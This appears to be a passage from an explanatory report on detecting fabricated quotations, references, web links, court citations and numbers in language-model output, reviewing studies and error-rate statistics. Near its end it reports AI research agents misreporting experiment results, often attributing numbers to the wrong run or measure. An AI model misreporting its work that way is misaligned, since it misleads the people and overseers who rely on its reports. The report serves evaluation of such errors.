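| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
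| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7 | 78.8 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 66.2 | 36.3 | 13.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 69.0 | 56.5 | 24.9 |

Normalisation makes almost no difference for the strongest models but a large difference for the weakest. Haiku does worse than GPT-4.1 mini when only exact matches count. After normalisation, Haiku does slightly better, because nearly a quarter of its quotations match the source only once normalised.

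The ellipsis rule is riskier. Suppose a document states, "The engineers did not at first recommend closing the bridge." The quotation "The engineers … recommend closing the bridge" would pass, because both pieces occur in order. A model could also insert "always" between two ellipses, since the program ignores such short pieces. In the study, this rule accounted for 7.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations and no more than 2.1% of any other model's. The clerk could reject quotations with an ellipsis, or read them herself.

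The failures in the study also include both invented quotations and genuine ones with the wrong section number, because the program searched only the section that the model cited. Searching the other sections for each failed quotation would have separated the two errors.

The largest gap in the table is between its last two columns. Almost all of Opus's claims came with a genuine quotation, but the judge found full support for only 37.1% of the claims. In one answer, Opus recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation recommended the aspirin but gave no starting week. A quotation check can't detect this error, because every quoted word is in the guideline. A simple extra check that the numbers in a claim also appear in its quotation could have detected it, since the number 12 appears only in the claim.

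The study's "strict" score counts the claims that a model judge, rather than string matching, finds fully supported. The judge sees the question, the claim and the accepted quotations, but not the rest of the guideline, so it misses evidence that the answering model read but didn't quote. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the full sections for the missing details, it found support for another 316 of Opus's claims, which raised the share with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The same model had originally judged the claims, so the 85.1% figure is less certain than a human check would be. Still, it suggests that Opus took most of the unsupported details from the guideline and quoted too little of it, rather than inventing them.

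Sentence length explains part of the difference between models. The judge found full support for 59.3% of Opus's cited claims with fewer than 25 words and 28.1% of those with 35 or more. GPT-5.4 did better than Opus at every length. Telling the models to quote support for every point in a claim improved most of their scores but hardly changed the share of verbatim quotations. The scores also vary between runs. In two repeat runs, full support for Opus was about 43%.

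Every question in the study had an answer in the guidelines, so the results don't show how often the models would invent a quotation if the evidence were missing. The clerk would most need the check in those cases.

### Approximate matching

Exact matching becomes harder when the program doesn't have the same text as the model. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, when they built a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked items. Gemini read 2,000 climate papers as PDFs and extracted facts such as "CESM2 has the component CAM6", which relates a climate model to its atmospheric part. It also had to supply a passage from the paper as evidence for each fact. A program then searched for that passage in a separately converted text of the paper.

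On its own, the search removed 1,578 of 39,964 facts (3.9%) because their passages were missing from the text. Some of these passages were presumably paraphrases or inventions. Others may have been accurate copies of text that the PDF conversion had garbled, and an exact search can't distinguish these cases.

The evidence search made no measurable difference to accuracy as rated by a model judge. The full set of checks left 23,327 facts, of which the judge considered 98.96% correct. Without the search, 845 more facts would have remained and the percentage would have been the same. This rating can miss the benefit of the search because the judge decided whether a passage supports a fact, and an invented passage can do that. Acharya and colleagues value the search because it lets a reader trace each fact to a place in a paper.

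Approximate matching is meant to recover the garbled passages by accepting text that is close enough. A common measure of similarity is 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer string. The tester chooses a threshold and counts any text with a similarity at or above it as a match.

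The choice of threshold changes the measured fabrication rate. Suppose a model fills 20 slots about the clerk's documents, and three entries have no exact match. One is "Ilsa Tarnwick", a misspelling of "Ilse Tarnwick". One of its 13 characters is wrong, so its similarity to the real name is 0.92. Another is "8 May 2024", given as the date of the inspection on 3 May. One of its ten characters is wrong, so its similarity to the real date is 0.90. The third is the Harlow survey, which resembles nothing in the documents.

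| Threshold | Entries not found | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | Ilsa Tarnwick, 8 May 2024, Harlow survey | 15% |
| 0.92 | 8 May 2024, Harlow survey | 10% |
| 0.90 | Harlow survey | 5% |

A threshold of 0.92 accepts the misspelling and rejects the wrong date, as most people would want, but only because the name happens to be long enough. With a shorter name, the misspelling would have scored below the wrong date. No threshold can reliably separate spelling mistakes from wrong facts, because the measure counts characters without regard to meaning.

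A similarity threshold is more likely to miss a reversed meaning in a long quotation. Removing "not" and a space from "We do not advise closing the bridge" deletes four of its 35 characters and lowers the similarity to 0.89. The same deletion in a 200-character passage lowers it only to 0.98, so the altered passage would pass almost any practical threshold.

Acharya and colleagues used thresholds in a different part of their system, to match names from the papers to items already in the database. They compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system linked a name automatically if the similarity was at least 0.80. For scores between 0.55 and 0.80, a language model chose among the closest candidates. For strict identifiers such as the names of climate models, they used string matching instead, which is sensible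 because names such as CAM5 and CAM6 are nearly identical but refer to different things.

The clerk could make a similar division. Record numbers, dates and amounts should match exactly after normalisation. For names and quotations, she could use approximate matching to find the closest passage, then compare it with the model's entry herself. If she has too many entries to read, she should report the rate at several thresholds as well as the exact-match rate. Auditing a sample would show how often each threshold misclassifies entries.

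### Adding learned similarity

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, go further and combine string matching with similarity of meaning. Their method, EAEV, extracts names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and finds the most relevant passage for each. It then calculates three scores:

- Identity is 1 if the entry occurs in the passage or the passage in the entry. Otherwise it is a measure of how many words they share.
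- Semantic similarity compares the embeddings of the entry and the passage.
- Consistency is the number of numerical values that the entry and the passage have in common, divided by the number of different values in the two together.

Unlike a search, the consistency score also depends on numbers that appear only in the passage. Suppose the passage is the clerk's inspection log, which contains the numbers 112, 3 and 2024. The correct entry "3 May 2024" contains two of these three numbers, so it scores 0.67. The wrong entry "8 May 2024" shares only 2024 with the log, and the two contain four different numbers in total, so it scores 0.25. The correct entry scores below 1 because the log also contains a record number, 112.

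EAEV adds the three scores with weights that depend on the type of entry, giving more weight to consistency for numbers and to identity and meaning for names. It subtracts a penalty if simple patterns reveal a contradiction. To guard against accidental matches, it then repeats the calculation after small changes, such as removing punctuation or deleting the strongest passage, and records the lowest score. In the experiments, this stability test contributed more than any other component. However, it could lower the scores of facts that appear only once. Ilse Tarnwick's name occurs in a single sentence of the clerk's documents, so deleting that sentence would remove most of the support for it.

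Jia and colleagues use these scores to label examples, then train a language model on those examples to repeat an answer and mark the unsupported entities. All their reported results come from the trained model, so EAEV as tested is a specialised model judge trained on labels derived from string and similarity scores.

The evaluation used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 50%. Averaged over three collections of questions, EAEV scored 84.7%, 79.6% and 87.6% with three different underlying models. The strongest competing method scored 82.4%, 77.0% and 84.2% with the same models. RAGAS, the tool that gave low scores to honest statements that information was missing in Mohammadi's pilot, scored between 74% and 77%.

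The gains are consistent but small. None of the eleven competing methods was a plain string search, so the experiments don't show how much the learned part adds to exact matching. The experiments also scored whole answers, so a method could get credit for flagging an answer even if it marked the wrong name in it. That would be little help to a clerk who wants to know which citation to remove.

Learned similarity can recognise paraphrases that nobody put on an alias list. It might connect "the Harlow report" with a Harlow Structural Survey in the source set, or "the town's elected members" with the council. But the clerk could no longer confirm a verdict by searching for a word. She would also need training data and a model to run, and retraining that model could change the verdicts on old answers.

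She can get some of the benefit without these drawbacks by using an embedding model to sort the "not found" entries by their similarity to the documents. She can then read the likely paraphrases first and add the genuine ones to her alias list. Finally, she reruns the exact search on every answer, so that the same list applies to every model.

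## Checking references outside a fixed set of sources

The clerk can search three documents for "Harlow" and get a complete answer because she has their full text. If she asks a model for published research on corroding bridge cables and gives it no documents, the model can cite any paper, web page or court case. Nobody has a full list of these, so she has to search registers, which are databases that record which works exist. Crossref, for example, holds the details publishers supply when they register a paper, and CourtListener is a free collection of US court opinions.

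Failing to find a reference is much weaker evidence of fabrication when the register is incomplete. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) extracted 27,949 case citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these used the numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, two commercial databases. A program that treated every missing case as invented would have been wrong about nearly all of the 2,854.

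### Confirmed, contradicted and unresolved

A check against registers therefore needs three outcomes:

- *Confirmed*: a register holds a record that agrees with the reference on every detail the tester compares.
- *Contradicted*: a record conflicts with the reference, for example because the identifier belongs to a different paper.
- *Unresolved*: the tester finds no matching record, or the records lack the details needed to decide.

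A contradicted reference could be a real paper cited with the wrong year. An entirely invented paper often ends up unresolved, because there is no record to contradict it.

When some references remain unresolved, the share that are faulty is best given as a range. Suppose the clerk checks 40 references, confirms 24, finds 4 contradicted and leaves 12 unresolved. If she is right about the 28 she resolved, between 4 and 16 of the 40 are faulty, or 10% to 40%.

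### Looking up one reference

Imagine that the model recommends "Cable Corrosion in Small Footbridges" by I. Moffat and J. Serrano, from a 2019 issue of the journal *Bridge Upkeep*. A lookup takes four steps:

1. **Identifier.** If the reference has a DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper, the program looks that up first, because it leads to at most one record. A DOI that leads nowhere could be invented or mistyped, so the program continues to the title.
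2. **Title.** The program searches several registers for the title and keeps the closest candidates.
3. **Authors and year.** These help to choose between candidates with similar titles, such as a conference paper and its later journal version.
4. **Field-by-field comparison.** The program compares every detail in the reference with the chosen record.

A working identifier is not enough to confirm a reference, because fabricated references can pair a valid link with an unrelated title or authors, as Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *CITECHECK*. Their system retrieves a candidate source from registers or the web, and a language model then scores how well it fits the reference. CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026) present in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, starts the comparison with fixed rules.

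CiteTracer first searches a store of known papers, then follows any links in the reference, queries eight scholarly databases and finally searches the web. It stops once the evidence supports a verdict of "real". To compare a reference with a record, it normalises each field and assigns a status. MATCH means that the two values are identical after normalisation, MISSING that at least one is empty, and MISMATCH that they differ. For the footbridge paper, the result might look like this:

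| Field | Reference | Register's record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Cable Corrosion in Small Footbridges | Cable corrosion in small footbridges | MATCH |
| Authors | I. Moffat, J. Serrano | Iain Moffat, Julia Serrano | MISMATCH |
| Year | 2019 | 2018 | MISMATCH |
| Journal | Bridge Upkeep | Bridge Upkeep | MATCH |
| Pages | 44–58 | None given | MISSING |

If a record matches every field in the reference, the rules accept the reference. Otherwise, CiteTracer stops being a string check and passes the case to the "Matcher Agent", which is a language model. The model would probably accept the initials, attribute the missing pages to a gap in the register and treat the year as a real conflict. Further models then give the final verdict. The clerk could use only the rules and read the remaining cases herself.

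When the input is a PDF, models also read the page and split each reference into fields before the rules run, so a misread title could cause a false mismatch. Using a structured reference file avoids this step.

Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 references, most of which they had altered in a controlled way. They report that the rules settled 61.7% without calling a model. The system judged only 967 references (39%) to be real, so the rules must have settled some faulty ones too, although the paper describes only how they accept good ones.

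CiteTracer's middle verdict, "potential", is narrower than "unresolved". It covers nicknames, non-academic sources such as blog posts, and minor details that no database records. A reference with no supporting evidence goes to the model that handles suspected hallucinations. Of 957 references that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated, CiteTracer labelled 929 as hallucinated and 28 as potential. The set contained no genuine references, so this test doesn't measure how often CiteTracer raises false alarms.

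False alarms were common in a small test of five other tools. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran the tools on 104 references from three documents and counted 33 references with problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the problem references. They blame errors in reading PDFs, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

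### How unresolved references change the rate

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models 144 research questions and requested references, without giving the models a search tool. They repeated this under five sets of instructions and collected 17,443 references. Their program looked each one up in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, another register of papers, and scored the candidates:

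*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement of the years and *v* the similarity of the journal or conference names, each from 0 to 1. A reference scoring at least 0.85 counted as "existing", and one scoring from 0.60 to below 0.85 counted as "unresolved". A reference with a lower score or no candidate counted as "fabricated".

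A single score does not show which field is wrong. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but a year off by five scores 0.85 and counts as existing. One with the right title, year and journal but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80 and counts as unresolved. A field-by-field comparison would report a conflict in both cases.

Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and instructions. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 existed, but they couldn't settle the other 15. The table shows the fabrication rate under the basic instructions, assuming that none, 16/35 or all of the unresolved references are fabricated.

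| Model | Unresolved | None fabricated | 16/35 fabricated | All fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 46.2% | 15.7% | 36.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 28.1% | 50.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 36.9% | 62.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.8% | 44.2% | 65.6% | 91.0% |

Claude's rate for the same answers can be 16% or 62%, depending on how unresolved references are counted. Llama does better than Qwen in the first two cases and worse in the third. The two commercial models do best in every case, so that finding doesn't depend on the counting method. The 16/35 column is only a rough guide, because it applies the result from one small sample to every model, and Claude's unresolved references may be real more often than Llama's.

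The way a model writes its references can also change how the program classifies them. When Zhao, Tang and Qian told models not to claim access to their training documents, the models supplied fewer DOIs and some references shifted from existing to unresolved. When a model leaves out identifiers, the program has fewer details it can show to be wrong.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 citations against three registers. He scored each match out of 100 with a similar formula. Scores of 80 or more counted as confirmed and scores from 65 to 79 as "probable", and there was no unresolved category. The headline hallucination rates, which count probable matches as hallucinated, ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

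Accepting the probable matches cuts Haiku's rate to 22.8%, and Kimi K2.5 becomes the worst model at 23.8%. Four of the ten models move at least two places in the ranking. The lower threshold seems closer to the truth. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for samples from each group, and it classified 71 of 75 probable matches and 8 of 75 references that had scored below 65 as real. Applying these proportions to all the citations gives an overall rate of about 17%, compared with 42% in the headline figures. The headline figures therefore look much too high, although Naser calls them conservative.

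Structural engineering, the clerk's subject, had the worst headline rate in this audit, at 50.1%, compared with 26.6% for artificial intelligence. Naser suggests that models were trained on less engineering research, though the registers' less complete coverage of engineering could also contribute.

Checkers can use agreement between models to help decide which unresolved references to investigate first. Titles that only one model produced matched a register 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models produced. Some of this difference may arise because models tend to agree on famous papers, which registers are also most likely to cover.

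### Counting invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large online collections (arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central) and avoided judging the references individually. A title search in two registers matched 95.1% of them, leaving more than five million unmatched. GPT-4o mini then removed non-academic sources and helped to repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search reduced it further.

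The share of references with no match was fairly steady until late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as the normal rate of indexing gaps and reading errors. They attribute the increase since then to language models. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before and 1.4% have none now, they would estimate that language models invented 0.4% of references. The method can't identify which references are invented.

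By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 1.91% in SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to December gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025.

The estimate assumes that nothing else raised the share of unmatched references. It would be too high if authors had also started to cite more works that registers don't cover. But papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' explanation. They consider the total a lower bound, partly because they checked only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as matched.

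Registers can also contain invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, but they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. If enough authors copy an invented reference, it will pass this test. A tester should look for a record of the work itself, such as a publisher's page.

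An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, started from identifiers instead, checking 97.1 million biomedical references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the record for its identifier didn't match and its title was missing from the major databases. The audit found 4,046 such references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The two sets of papers differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the audit's stricter rule, which also excludes any invented reference without an identifier.

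Both studies found a steep rise. The *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nonexistent references in nearly 300 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

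### Web addresses

A program can check a web address by requesting the page, but a dead link may once have worked. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a link as "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it didn't.

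Across ten models and research agents, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as hallucinated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate of both. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% counted as hallucinated, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. The paper gives a total of 53,090 links for this part of the study, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

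Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but they acknowledge in a footnote that real pages may be missing from the archive. Their method counts these pages as hallucinated, which can inflate the rates, so "not archived" is a more accurate label than "hallucinated."

Some websites also block automated requests. In a second test of 168,021 links from three models, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which restricts automated checks. The researchers opened a few by hand and counted all the Reddit links as working, which gave GPT-5.1 a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

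The researchers also built a checking tool that labels a link "unknown" when the response is unclear. When they opened 600 of the unknown links in a real browser, 89% were live or led to pages that existed but blocked access. Far fewer of the unresolved references that Zhao, Tang and Qian checked turned out to be real, so a tester can't apply a correction for one kind of reference to another.

Giving three models this tool while they wrote reduced the share of dead links from 4.9–16.0% to less than 1%. The test measures only whether links work, so a model could pass it by replacing a dead link with a live page on the wrong subject.

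### Court records

The numbers in a US case citation work almost like an identifier. In "Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338", they refer to page 1338 of volume 15 of a published series of court decisions. A program can look up that location and compare the case name there with the one in the citation. If a model writes "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", the names won't match, even if a case called Boone v. Vinson exists.

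Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation behind CourtListener, offers two free ways to check legal citations. Its Citation Lookup page takes one citation at a time and opens the case. A developer can also send the text of a whole brief to a programming interface that compares every citation with more than 18 million in CourtListener. Hicks explains that both tools check only whether a case exists.

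Liu and colleagues used CourtListener and Westlaw to check more than 8,000 case citations that eight versions of ChatGPT's models wrote for 92 legal drafting tasks. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the cited location. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited less famous cases, which free collections are more likely to lack.

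The researchers then tested whether models could find errors in legal writing. They inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and added model-written summaries of cases, many of them inaccurate. Each model could search legal databases and the web. Four of the five models found most of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Misquotations and misdescriptions were harder to find. GPT-5 found 82.6% of the misquotations and 84.0% of the misdescriptions, while weaker models found only about half. GPT-5 found just 18.2% of wrong page references, largely because free collections often lack the official page numbers. More than half of the passages GPT-5 flagged were not among the known errors.

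Exact matching should do better than GPT-5 on the misquotations if the program has the full opinion, because the researchers created them by replacing one or two words. The program would need a rule for the square brackets that lawyers use to mark a changed letter, as in "[T]he".

The test also included 129 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Qwen3.5 flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 confirmed 24 citations through other sources and, given the evidence it had, correctly left another 60 undecided.

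## Measuring how often the check is wrong

The clerk's program can be wrong in two ways. It raises a *false alarm* when it flags an entry that the documents do support, for example because they use a firm's full name and her alias list lacks the abbreviation. A *miss* is a fabrication that the program passes. To count either error, someone has to know the right verdict without relying on the program. The usual measures are:

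- *Sensitivity*, the share of fabricated entries that the check flags. This is recall under another name.
- *Specificity*, the share of sound entries that the check passes.
- *Precision*, the share of flagged entries that really are fabricated.

Sensitivity means little on its own, because a program that flagged every citation would score 100%. The test in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) contained only fabricated citations, as did CiteTracer's test on rejected references, so both measured only sensitivity.

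Reading only the flagged entries cannot reveal what the check missed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) measured both false alarms and misses. Its detector used word patterns to find out whether a model's explanation mentioned a particular cue. On the main model, 35 of the 41 hits were genuine. To look for misses, the researchers searched the remaining explanations with a much wider vocabulary and read every candidate. Across 8,464 explanations, they found eight missed mentions. In seven of them, the output limit had cut the text off just before the identifying word, so a longer limit might have prevented those misses but more patterns would not have.

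### Seeding answers with known fabrications

If fabrications are rare, a random sample of answers may contain too few to measure sensitivity, but the clerk can make as many seeded answers as she wants. Running them through the whole program also tests the steps around the string comparison, such as parsing the answer and extracting text from a PDF.

Suppose a correct answer names Ilse Tarnwick as the engineer and cites the contractor's letter. The clerk could replace that entry with any of these:

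| Seeded entry | Document cited | Kind of seed | Verdict from exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorbin Vasst | Contractor's letter | Random name | Not found |
| Martin Hale | Contractor's letter | Plausible name that is absent from the documents | Not found |
| Daniel Reeve | Contractor's letter | Name from another document | Found elsewhere |
| Daniel Reeve | Council minutes | Name from another document, with that document cited | Found in the cited source |
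| Ilse Tarnwich | Contractor's letter | Near-copy of the real name | Not found |

Exact matching cannot detect the error about Reeve when the answer cites the minutes, because the minutes contain his name and only his role is wrong. A program that searched the three documents as one text would miss the error in both rows. Neither Reeve entry is an unsupported entity, so the clerk should report them separately from the invented names. Exact matching also cannot detect when a genuine source doesn't support the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) ranks this error as the most severe of its three levels.

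The near-copy would probably fool a tired reader, but exact matching catches it easily because one letter differs. If the clerk switches to approximate matching with a threshold of 0.92, the check will miss it. A shortened record number is riskier, because a search that ignored word boundaries would find "FB-11" inside "FB-112".

Sensitivity can vary so much between kinds of seeded error that an average hides the kinds the check often misses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on citation errors at three levels of difficulty. They caught nearly all the easy ones. In court opinions, they caught 73.6% to 93.0% of the medium errors but only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hard ones, which cited the right case but pointed to the wrong place in it. One model also flagged about a third of the valid citations.

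If the clerk needs a single figure for sensitivity, she should weight each kind of fabrication by how often it occurs in real answers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Sixty-six were invented outright and 27 mixed real details with false ones. If a check caught 98% of the first group and 80% of the second, its sensitivity would be 93% when weighted by these counts, compared with 89% for a plain average. The weights are doubtful because the collection contains only fabrications that someone caught.

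Reading each miss can also prevent a wasted repair. In ten of the twelve known cases where Kwon's rules missed lost hearsay, the program had matched the sentences correctly, but its word lists lacked the expressions used, such as "scuttlebutt". Before the misses were read, substring matching had seemed to be the cause and embeddings the fix.

### From the flagged share to the true rate

Suppose the clerk checks 1,000 filled slots with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, and 50 of the slots (5%) are fabricated. The table gives the expected counts, which are averages and so needn't be whole numbers.

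| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Sound | 28.5 | 921.5 | 950 |
| All slots | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

The check flags 7.6% of the slots, about one and a half times the true rate of fabrication. Its precision is 47.5/76, or 62.5%. More than a third of the flags are false alarms, even though the check passes 97% of sound entries, because sound entries outnumber fabrications by 19 to 1. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 24% if 1% of the slots were fabricated and 89% if 20% were. Precision measured on a batch full of seeded fabrications is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary answers.

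If the clerk knows the sensitivity *Se* and the specificity *Sp*, she can work back from the flagged share *q* to the true rate *r*. The flagged share has two parts, the fabrications caught and the false alarms:

*q* = *Se* × *r* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*r* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Here that is (0.076 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.046/0.92 = 0.05, which recovers the 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The method corrects only the total, so the clerk still has to read the 76 flagged entries to find the false alarms.

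Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the correction requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the main data as in the data used to measure them. Seeded answers may violate this assumption, because sensitivity measured on random names will be too high if the model's real inventions are harder to catch. The correction also fails if the check performs exactly at chance, because then *Se* + *Sp* = 1 and the formula divides by zero.

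Both measures must also use the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) acknowledges that its illustration mixes units, combining a sensitivity per type of defect with a flagged share per turn of conversation. The clerk would make the same mistake if she measured sensitivity per slot and then used it to correct the share of answers that contain a fabrication.

The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the check flagged only 2% of slots, less than the 3% false alarm rate implied by its specificity, the corrected rate would be about −1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but the tester should also doubt the measured specificity when the result is clearly negative. Corrections of this kind also can't produce a positive rate when the check flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five*, where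 a model judge flagged nothing in a batch with 23 defects confirmed by human reviewers.

### Errors in the correction itself

The measured sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Let *n* be the number of slots checked, and let *m* and *k* be the numbers of fabricated and sound entries used to measure the check. The variance that Edwards and colleagues give is

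[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *Se*(1 − *Se*)*r*²/*m* + *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)(1 − *r*)²/*k*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

and its square root is the standard error. When fabrications are rare, *r*² is tiny and (1 − *r*)² is close to 1, so the sound entries matter far more than the seeded ones. If the clerk measured her check on 100 of each, the standard error of her 5% would be about 2.0 percentage points. Using 1,000 sound entries would reduce it to 1.1 points, while adding more seeds would make almost no difference.

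Edwards and colleagues' own example has this problem. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The study that had measured the test's accuracy included 221 infected people but only 32 uninfected ones. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

Comparing two models is harder because a check can have different error rates for each. Suppose models A and B both fabricate 5% of their entries, but B abbreviates more names, so the check's specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.92 for B. The check flags 12.35% of B's entries. Correcting that with the specificity measured on A gives (0.1235 − 0.03)/0.92, or about 10%, so B seems to fabricate twice as often as A.

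Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found real cases of this with model judges. On biology questions, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying one set of error rates to both models could put the less accurate model ahead with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model at least once, although this loses some of the labour saved by sharing them. The clerk could do this by reading a sample of sound entries from each model.

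### An audit of a substring scorer

Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, audited the string scorer of a benchmark that tests whether memory systems for AI agents can delete or replace stored facts. A system passes a case if the ten texts it retrieves contain every required string and no forbidden one.

One system, Lethe, failed 141 of 385 difficult cases. Yang sampled 50 failures across the categories and had Claude Opus read the retrieved texts. It classed 35 as genuine failures and 15 as scoring errors. In seven of the 15, the forbidden identifier was part of a longer one that was supposed to remain, as "TXN-12345" is part of "TXN-123456". The other eight came from tests of replaced facts, some of them paraphrased. In these, the old fact appeared only in a clause about the past, but the scorer ignored tense.

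The 30% doesn't apply to all of Lethe's failures. The 15 errors came from categories that account for only 17 of the 141 failures, and Claude found none in the other categories it sampled. If the unsampled cases follow the same pattern, about 11% or 12% of the 141 failures are scorer errors, and Lethe's true pass rate is about 67% instead of 63%.

No person repeated Claude's review. On a different task in the same study, judging whether test cases were well formed, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the majority of ten human annotators on 99 of 100 judgments, which is encouraging. Two other models agreed on 79 and 58. The audit also covered only failures, so it couldn't find cases that the scorer had wrongly passed.

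When a short identifier appears inside a longer one, Yang's scorer raises a false alarm because it counts any match as a failure. The clerk's program counts a match as support, so the same accidental match hides a fabrication.

### Tracing numbers to experiment records

Numbers are more likely than names to match by accident. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a check for numbers in papers written by AI research agents. They used a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on fifteen research problems and handed in their result files. A model judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents had invented their results or misreported real ones.

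Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. The other 53 were unsupported: 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were missing from the files. A typical misattribution was a standard deviation reported as an average. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

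The checker first looks for the number in files that the experiments produced, ignoring the paper's own text and the agent's notes. A stored value matches if it rounds to the reported one. The checker then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each matching record. If *C* is the set of words in the paper's sentence or table cell and *E* the set attached to the record, the score is

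*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

where the bars mean the number of words in a set. For example, if the sentence has four relevant words, the record has five and they share three, there are six different words in total and the score is 3/(√6 × √4), or 0.61. The best record has to score at least 0.12.

The last step is a decoy test. The checker changes the number's final digits by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each direction, so the decoys for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593, and scores each decoy the same way as the real number. It certifies the real number only if it scores higher than every decoy. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a record labelled as half-chain entropy and scored higher than all its decoys. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 records, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The annotators agreed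 with both decisions.

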